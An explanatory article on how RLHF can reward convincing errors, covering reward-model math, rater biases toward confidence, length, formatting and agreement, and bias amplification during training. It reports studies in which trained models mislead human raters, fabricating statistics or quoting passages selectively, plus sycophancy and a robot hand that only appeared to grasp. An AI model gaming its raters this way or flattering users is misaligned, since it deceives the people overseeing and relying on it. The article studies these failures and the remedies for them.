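# Can Better Human Raters Stop AI Training from Rewarding Convincing Errors?

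## How human ratings train a model, and two ways errors can win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People called raters score or compare the answers, typically by reading two replies to the same question and picking the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and train the model to produce answers that raters, or a second model imitating raters, would score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the modern form of the method, at first for video games and simulated robots.

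A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. At that stage it can continue a document but isn't yet a useful assistant, and human ratings help to make it one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and disclose little about how they run it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid workers. Human ratings are only one source of reward today. Developers can often check mathematics and code automatically against a known solution. For open-ended answers, some now have an AI judge apply a written list of criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI judgments is used to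 train the newest models.

Raters make mistakes. When they approve a wrong answer, it receives the same reward as a right one, and training then reinforces the error by making similar answers more common.

### From a comparison to a score

The question "Which planet has the shortest day?" might get two answers. Answer A is Mercury, with two confident paragraphs explaining that Mercury is closest to the Sun and moves fastest. Answer B is one line saying that it is Jupiter, whose day is a little under ten hours. B is correct. A confuses the day with the year. Mercury has the shortest year, but its day lasts for months.

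A rater might record a preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually keep only which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative and both may be wrong.

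The choices then go into a reward model, a model trained to predict raters' judgments. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced, so that it puts out a single number for each answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

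Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose 100 raters see the pair and 80 of them choose Mercury. The score gap that best fits those votes is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, because sigmoid(1.39) is 0.80, the share of raters who chose Mercury. Lambert stresses that only the gap matters, so scores of 1.39 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 11.39 and 10. Either way, the reward model ranks the wrong answer above the right one. It has still fitted the data correctly, because the data doesn't record which answer is true.

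In the last step, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In practice, developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization, which is based on the same formula.

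### Correct, approved, and predicted to be approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together.

The first is correctness. Jupiter is the right answer regardless of what anyone thinks. For harder questions, establishing the truth may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every answer in a training run.

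The second is the rating, which is what one person says about the answer in the time available. People in a hurry take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' work typically spent three to five seconds on a comparison, which is reasonable for a two-second clip of a simulated robot but far too short for a legal memo.

The third is the predicted rating, which is the reward model's output. Training usually aims to increase this one because it takes little compute to calculate repeatedly.

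Errors can win approval in two ways. First, the reward model can mispredict the raters, for instance by giving a high score to near-gibberish that any person would reject. Wen and colleagues regard this as the less harmful failure, because people who see the output can recognize it as bad and refuse it. Second, the raters themselves can mistake a wrong answer for a right one, which removes that protection. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted careless raters would reproduce their mistakes, so better raters mainly help with this second failure.

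Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that one score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. An answer can lose points for being wrong and win them back by being pleasant to read.

The standard measure of how often raters fall for errors is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct. Suppose a rater looks at 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and approves 84 of the correct ones and 50 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 50%. The share of *approved* answers that are wrong is a different figure, 50 out of 134, or 37%, and it depends on how often the model is right. The false positive rate depends on both the rater and the errors, so it rises when the errors become more convincing, even if the rater is as careful as before.

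### Why more raters do not fix a shared mistake

Developers can reduce noise, the rating mistakes that differ from rater to rater, by using more raters and averaging their ratings. Averaging does not remove a shared bias, which is a leaning that most raters have in common.

Suppose five raters each estimate how many points better the Jupiter answer is than the Mercury answer. A fully informed judge would put the gap at +1. In the third column below, each rater makes only a personal error. In the fourth, every rater also gives the Mercury answer two extra points for sounding confident.

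| Rater | Personal error | Gap with noise only | Gap with noise and shared bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | +1 | −1 |

With noise alone, raters 2 and 5 prefer the wrong answer, yet the average comes out right. The errors cancel exactly because the example's numbers were chosen that way. Real errors cancel roughly, and if they are independent, quadrupling the number of raters halves the typical error that remains. Averaging can't remove the two-point leaning that the raters share. Five thousand raters with that leaning would still put Mercury ahead by one point, and the larger number of raters would make everyone more confident in the result.

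RLHF has allowed for noise from the start. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so their formula never predicts a preference with more than 95% certainty. Shared bias is harder to allow for, and Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove why in *BA-DPO*. In their model, each rater adds a personal bonus to any answer with some feature, such as greater length. With enough overlap in what the raters judged, the votes reveal how much the raters' bonuses differ, but not the average bonus. If every rater's bonus were two points smaller and the feature's real worth two points larger, the model would predict exactly the same votes. The votes alone therefore can't show whether long answers are better or all the raters overrate them.

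This is also why agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right. Raters share a bias toward confident, long and well-formatted answers, and comparing their votes can't reveal a bias they all share. Detecting it requires questions with known answers, a source to check, or someone who knows the subject.

### Blind selection and the deliberate persuader

A reward for fooling raters leaves open how a model comes to fool them.

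In blind selection, training makes approved kinds of answer more common without the model representing or aiming at the rater's weaknesses. Something similar happens when a gardener weeds a carrot bed by eye. The gardener pulls up whatever looks like a weed, so the weeds that resemble carrots survive and set seed, and after enough seasons the bed is full of them. The Mercury answer could spread this way. Some of a model's answers happen to sound surer, those answers score better whether or not they are true, and the style becomes more frequent. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a robot hand came to rest between the camera and an object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it".

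A deliberate persuader is a model, or a person in an experiment, that uses what it knows about the rater to choose what to say in order to win approval. A man selling a car with a failing gearbox does the same thing if he notices that the buyer knows about rust but nothing about transmissions, so he shows off the clean underbody and keeps the test drive short.

Better raters affect blind selection and deliberate deception differently. Under blind selection, training removes the errors that raters can now catch, and errors that fool the improved raters have to arise by chance before training can reinforce them. A model that deceives deliberately can adapt to the better raters right away. If training continues, blind selection also continues, favoring whatever errors the better raters still miss.

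A real model could fall anywhere between these two extremes. For example, it might write differently for beginners and specialists because each audience approved of a different style. That model would have some information about its readers, but it might not aim to get errors past them. Wen and colleagues make a related distinction between unintended "sophistry", which emerges from ordinary training, and intended sophistry, which researchers induce with special prompts, data or rewards. Their distinction is about what the developers intended, so it doesn't settle what happens inside the model. Ordinary training might in principle produce a model that deliberately persuades people, even if no developer intended it.

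Developers can't tell from a single approved error which process produced it, because either could produce the same two paragraphs about Mercury. They can learn more by checking whether the model's errors change when the rater changes, or when they tell the model something new about the rater.

### Getting stricter is not the same as getting better

If a remedy cuts the false positive rate from 50% to 16%, raters may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be rejecting more answers, correct and incorrect alike.

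Signal detection theory, a standard account of how observers make yes-or-no judgments, separates the two possibilities. Each answer leaves the rater with some amount of evidence that it is correct, and the rater approves it if the evidence clears a bar. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells right answers from wrong ones: the distance between the evidence that right answers typically produce and the evidence that wrong answers produce, relative to its spread. The threshold is where the bar sits, or how readily the rater approves answers in general. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates:

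sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, and F is the false positive rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the rater is strict. The first row below describes the rater from the earlier example, who judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

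| Rater | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Stricter | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 | 67% |
| More discerning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |

The stricter rater approves far fewer errors and is no better at spotting them. The price is half of the correct answers.

The effect of stricter rating on training depends on the form of the ratings. If raters compare pairs of answers, and a rater who becomes stricter marks both down by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and the reward model does not change. If raters approve or reject single answers, strictness does affect training, but it discourages the correct answers they reject as well as the errors.

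A higher bar is sometimes right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, bases the best threshold on how common errors are and how harmful it is to approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. If nine answers in ten are correct and both mistakes are equally harmful, a rater should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a correct one. If approving a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the evidence only needs to be at least as likely with a wrong answer as with a correct one. A test that scores only the errors people catch, in the paper's words, "rewards suspicion". A study of better raters must therefore count the correct answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they approve.

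### Four remedies

Developers can hire raters with domain expertise, such as cardiologists to compare answers about heart drugs. They can give raters more time per answer to work through arguments rather than just take in their tone. They can supply fact-checking tools, such as a search engine or an AI assistant that looks for mistakes, so that raters don't have to judge claims by how they sound. They can also train and calibrate existing raters by giving them practice answers whose correctness is known and showing them where they misjudged.

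## What raters reward besides correctness

All four remedies address raters' tendency to favor some answers for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. Researchers have studied confident wording, length, formatting and agreement with the user the most. The evidence is strong for some of these and mixed for others. In a few cases, these features influence raters less than they influence the reward models meant to imitate those raters.

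### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They sometimes added an instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Raters hired online marked the errors they found in the responses, without seeing these instructions.

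Telling a model to sound sure might also change how often it is wrong, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, as a standard to compare the raters with. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by hired raters | Marked wrong by the authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
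| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The hired raters found the fewest errors where the authors found the most. They marked a little over half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. If the authors had merely been stricter by a constant factor, the ratio would have been the same for both.

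The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically made just over £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which is too little time for most people to check many facts.

The study's main weakness is that the "experts" who set its standard of truth were the authors, who knew what hypothesis they were testing. They also judged only 300 examples, about 60 for each of the five versions of the instructions (including two that varied how complex the language was), so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly luck. The finding that hired raters miss most of the errors in authoritative text is more reliable because the gap there is so large.

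Hosking and colleagues also asked one group of raters to score overall quality from 1 to 5 and another to score how assertive each answer was. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation can't show whether raters reward confidence or good answers simply come across as confident. The hidden instructions don't settle this either, because they changed more than the tone. Under the cautious instruction, the models wrote shorter answers and refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an instruction.

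In a separate experiment in the same paper, one group of raters checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the answers by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting material that the user had supplied.

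Part of this may be a measurement problem. If raters overlook most factual errors, the errors they mark are a poor guide to which answers are wrong, and the penalty for being wrong looks smaller than it is. A wrong answer may keep a high score because raters missed the error, or because they noticed it and didn't much mind. The regression can't separate these two explanations, but the difference matters for the remedies because expertise and fact-checking tools help raters notice errors without making them care more about the ones they notice.

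### Expressed doubt

More recent studies look at what happens when a model expresses doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people read a conversation about a puzzle. A "helper" gave an instruction, and a "worker" placed a piece and replied. The worker got only 36% of the pieces right. Each participant saw one style of reply and judged whether the worker's move was correct.

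People trusted the least informative replies most. After generic replies, they rated the moves 77.6 out of 100 for correctness on average and accepted 78.3% of the wrong ones. More detailed replies without hedges reduced the share of wrong moves accepted to 57.1%. Hedged replies lowered the average rating to 56.1 and the share of wrong moves accepted to 36.4%, close to the 30.1% accepted by people who could see the board.

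Hedging made people stricter and also better at telling right moves from wrong ones. But this improvement seems to depend on where the hedges appear. In an exploratory version, the replies contained hedges only when a measure of uncertainty passed a set level. People then accepted half of the wrong moves, and their judgment didn't improve in the same way. Each version had only 42 participants, so the percentages are rough.

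Doubtful wording can do harm in a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading an AI model's reply to someone who believed them. The models' replies to questions of this kind averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which disputed the false statement. After reading replies that disputed the statement indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification, English speakers rated it inaccurate only 28.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% after replies that said outright that it was false. Results for German speakers were similar, but for Chinese speakers, the only replies that reliably moved beliefs in the right direction first affirmed the statement and then disputed it indirectly.

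This experiment measured what readers believed, and nobody scored the replies. But a rater who misses a correction can't reward it, so a model that politely corrects a user may get no more reward than one that doesn't correct the mistake.

### Length and formatting

The best recent figures on length come from MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons in which two raters hired online and two experts judged each pair of answers. Ferrara and colleagues analyzed the 30,847 judgments that weren't ties. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one about 73% of the time.

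This is a gap of 0.99 in log-odds, the scale of a reward model's scores. Answers with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points, beat answers without it by nearly the same margin, 0.98. Adding the two gaps together would be wrong, because they come from the same judgments and long answers may also tend to be formatted.

The preference for length levels off quickly. When Ferrara and colleagues counted only pairs in which one answer was at least three times as long as the other, the gap was 1.05, hardly more than before. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

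Longer answers are often better than short ones, because they cover more of the question or explain a step that the short answer skips. The gap between 50% and the 73% of pairs in which raters chose the longer answer is therefore not a reliable measure of bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 of every 100 pairs. Raters with perfect judgment would then choose it 65% of the time, and bias would account for 8 percentage points rather than 23. If it were better in 80 of every 100 pairs, the same 73% would mean that raters undervalue length.

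Nobody knows the true size of the bias in MultiPref. Ferrara and colleagues estimated it at 0.69 to 0.81, instead of 0.99, when they fitted a correction that could attribute some of the preference to the answers themselves. But votes alone can't confirm how much of the preference comes from the answers and how much comes from bias.

### Changing one trait at a time

A better way to isolate a trait is to compare two versions of the same answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five traits, with 100 questions for each. They had a language model write an answer, rewrite it with more of the trait, and then rewrite that version to remove the trait. They compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel.

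Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then gave the same kinds of pairs to four reward models, all trained on one collection of 80,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each group chose the version with more of the trait.

| Trait added | Human raters | Reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
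| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly lower |
| Vagueness | much lower than the reward models | about 61% |

Raters and reward models both favor lists, so if that is a fault, the raters share it. They disagree about length and jargon. Raters rejected the padded version two times out of three, while the reward models usually preferred it. Hiring better raters to judge these pairs would do little to correct the preference for padding, because the existing raters already usually choose the shorter answer. The reward models seem to have exaggerated mild patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer used technical terms, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

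The result for length differs from MultiPref, where raters chose the longer answer 73% of the time, most likely because the extra words were of a different kind. In MultiPref, longer answers could be longer because they contained more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for an answer that was longer with nothing else changed, which is close to asking for padding. Raters seem to like extra length when it adds content and dislike it otherwise. They may still be too generous to long answers whose extra content is false, but neither study tested that.

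Jargon may work the same way. One of the rewrites turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Raters disliked this, but they might not mark down an answer for a couple of well-placed technical terms. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the complexity of an answer's language and its overall score.

The votes also suggest which preferences raters share. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length, so the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. It averaged 80.7% for structure, with unanimous votes on about two pairs in five. Preferences about length therefore look more like individual taste, some of which averaging would remove, while the preference for lists looks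 more like one that most raters share.

These numbers should be read with some caution. After the researchers removed ties and split votes, about 90 pairs per trait remained, so a figure such as 33.7% could be off by ten points in either direction. Raters also had to write a reason for each choice, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

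### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. A common explanation, that raters like agreement and so training on their ratings produces models that agree, has weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human raters were about evenly split between agreeable and neutral versions of a response. AI judges chose the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, which is a problem for developers who use them to replace human raters.

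Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for answers that validate the user in three large collections of human ratings. They used an AI model to grade how far each answer validated what the user had said, from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They also used it to judge whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is appropriate.

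The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. In the HH-RLHF collection, for example, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
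| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for answers that agree with the user appears in cases where the user deserves agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where raters strongly favored answers that validated users who were morally in the wrong, for instance in a dispute with someone else.

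The difference may come from who does the rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, so the voter has usually made the claim. The raters for HH-RLHF were paid workers who judged as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries to study differences in values. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend has more reason than a paid stranger to resent being told they started it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, what examples they see and what instructions they receive.

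The study only analyzes existing ratings, and the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better written. The AI grader is also imperfect, although it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test cases.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found in an experiment that people give lower ratings to an assistant that challenges them. It randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

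In a separate test, where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. Yet participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.73 versus 4.26).

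Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have objected to how the model disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. The experiment also can't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and policy questions have no answer key. The results do suggest a limit to flattery, since the two agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time.

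*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a clue to why people like agreement. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing whom to talk to is different from grading an answer, but a rater who gives one overall score can't record feeling understood separately from getting useful advice.

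### Why raters rely on style

Style is easier to judge than correctness. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, has headings or sounds confident, but has to consult another source to check a date or a dosage. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed closely on whether a model had refused a request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.64).

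Once raters decide that an answer is bad in one way, they also seem to find unrelated faults in it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and consistent.

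Relying on style can be reasonable. A rater with three minutes to check a dozen claims has to use whatever evidence is available, and style is often evidence. Longer answers may contain more information, and when an answer agrees with the user, the user is often right.

Hedging also gives raters some evidence about whether an answer is correct, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows how limited that evidence is. Across the models in that study, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, compared with about 44% for all answers (calculated from the study's other figures). Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Raters are therefore right to be wary of hedged answers, but the lack of a hedge is little reason to trust an answer.

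Even this modest usefulness depends on why an answer sounds confident or cautious. A model that hedges when it lacks information gives raters a real clue. In the experiment with hidden instructions, the experimenters set the tone, and raters trusted the authoritative answers more even though the cautious ones were, if anything, wrong less often. Raters could not tell from the text why a model sounded sure, and training on their ratings can break the link between tone and accuracy in much the same way.

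## How training turns rater mistakes into convincing errors

A model trained on ratings can exaggerate the raters' preferences. If raters slightly favor confident answers, the model may sound confident nearly all the time, even when it is wrong. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the preference, how closely the developer keeps the model to its starting point, and what the model could already write. Under idealized conditions, a short formula gives the result exactly.

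### How a score changes an answer's probability

With the penalty for drifting from the starting model included, developers train the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × drift

The score, r, comes from the reward model, and the developer chooses β, a positive number. Drift is the KL divergence, calculated by dividing each answer's new probability by its starting probability, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the answers that the trained model writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing and positive otherwise. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can move toward high scores.

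The best possible model by this measure gives each answer the following probability:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To show why this is the best solution, we call the right-hand side the target. Rearranging the equation gives r = β × log(target / starting probability) + β × log Z. When we substitute this for r in the quantity above, the starting probabilities cancel, leaving a constant, β × log Z, minus β times the new model's drift from the target. Drift can't be negative and is zero only when the model matches the target, so the model does best by matching it exactly.

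Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to study why trained models agree with users. They point out that real training only approximates it, because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and developers have limited computing power. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

Small differences in score have large effects because the score is in an exponent. A one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds relative to its rival by e², or about 7.4, when β is 0.5, and by about 55 when β is 0.25.

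### A worked example

Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's answers to a set of questions are correct and plain, 20% are correct and confident, 20% are wrong and plain, and 20% are wrong and confident. Raters give an answer *a* points for being correct and *b* points for sounding confident, so *r* = *a*(correct) + *b*(confident). The developer sets β to 0.5.

When a = 0.5 and b = 1, correct, confident answers each score 1.5, so their starting share of 0.2 is multiplied by exp(3) to give 4.02. The same calculation gives 1.09 for correct, plain answers, 1.48 for wrong, confident ones and 0.20 for wrong, plain ones. The total is 6.78, of which correct answers make up 5.10, or 75%. The table shows this case and two others.

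| | Start | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, plain | 40% | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Correct, confident | 20% | 42% | 59% | 52% |
| Wrong, plain | 20% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong, confident | 20% | 42% | 22% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 53% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of errors that sound confident | 50% | 88% | 88% | 73% |

When raters reward only confidence, accuracy falls to 53% because the starting model was right in two-thirds of its plain answers but only half of its confident ones. If the confident answers had been right more often than the plain ones, the same raters would have raised accuracy without noticing any errors. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule that training makes a fault more common exactly when the fault is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers.

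In the middle case, accuracy rises by 15 points, which most developers would see as a success. Plain errors almost disappear, but confident errors rise slightly, from 20% to 22% of all answers. If readers accept 30% of plain errors and 60% of confident ones, their false positive rate rises from 45% before training to 56% after it, even though they are exactly as careful as before.

The last column shows the effect of better raters, who give more credit for correctness and less for confidence. Raising a alone from 0.5 to 1 brings accuracy to 89%, but 88% of the errors still sound confident. Halving b alone from 1 to 0.5 brings accuracy to only 78% and lowers the confident share of errors to 73%. In this example, most of the gain in accuracy comes from raters noticing errors and caring about them, while resisting a confident tone mainly makes the remaining errors less likely to sound confident.

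This arithmetic doesn't require the model to intend anything. Training multiplies the probabilities of answers that the model already wrote sometimes, which is a form of blind selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation, a standard equation from evolutionary biology, describes how traits such as confident prose spread during this kind of training. If an answer's trait is fixed, the change in the trait's average level equals its covariance with the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability.

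The example is optimistic in assuming that the model starts out correct 60% of the time. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer, so it can't help an answer whose probability is zero. Suppose the model always gets a certain question wrong, and half of its answers sound confident. Even raters who catch every error can't teach it the correct answer by rewarding what it writes. If they also give a point for confidence, 88% of its answers to that question will be confident errors after training. Convincing errors should therefore be most common on questions that are too hard for the model.

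### Evidence that training amplifies a bias

Ferrara and colleagues tested amplification with a trait unrelated to quality. They signed each answer in a public collection with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then compared the answers, leaning toward each favored trait by about one point on average. A model that started with an even split ended up giving the favored kind of name a 96% probability, or odds of 24 to 1. According to the formula, a shared bias of c points multiplies the odds by exp(c/β), so a moderate bias can make a model show the favored trait almost every time.

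Results with real reward models are more mixed. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and corrections usually scored higher on the rest.

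They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement with the wrong guess where the reward favored agreement, and less where it favored correction. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which of the two the reward favors for a given question.

Developers could try to limit the damage by raising β. Because r/β contains a/β and b/β, doubling β has the same effect as halving both the reward for correctness and the reward for confidence. In the middle case of the example, doubling β would lower the confident share of errors from 88% to 73% but also cut accuracy from 75% to 68%.

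Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found this trade-off in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They first trained a model on flawed example answers, then on comparisons from a smaller model that often picked the worse answer. On grade-school mathematics, a weak drift penalty made performance worse because the model learned the comparisons' mistakes. A strong penalty prevented that, but also prevented most of the improvement the model needed. When the comparisons always favored the better answer, a weak penalty worked best. Accurate ratings make it safe for developers to train harder, and no setting of the penalty can substitute for them.

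### An experiment with real raters

The best-known test of whether this process fools people is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. It used models with about seven billion parameters, which are tiny by today's standards, so its numbers don't measure how current systems behave.

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer, and the wrong option was the one that had misled them most often. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

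The researchers used three training rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was meant to imitate a human rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49). The correlation with the two easiest tests was almost as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63).

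People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The reading raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programming raters were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers had used a trial round to dismiss people who agreed with the model blindly or tested carelessly, and they paid raters more for correct verdicts.

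Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters' verdicts changed a great deal.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

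The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Laziness probably doesn't explain the rise either, since the reading raters used their full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Nor can a few gullible raters account for it, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

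Greater leniency doesn't fully explain the first row either. About half of the reading answers were correct, so a rater with any ability to tell right from wrong would err less than half the time, however lenient or strict. The 58.5% error rate suggests that the arguments led people toward the wrong verdict, though part of that rate may come from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection.

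### Which errors survived

In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. What the original version made up was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and raters noticed. The trained version supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch because a rater who checks the quotation will find it in the passage.

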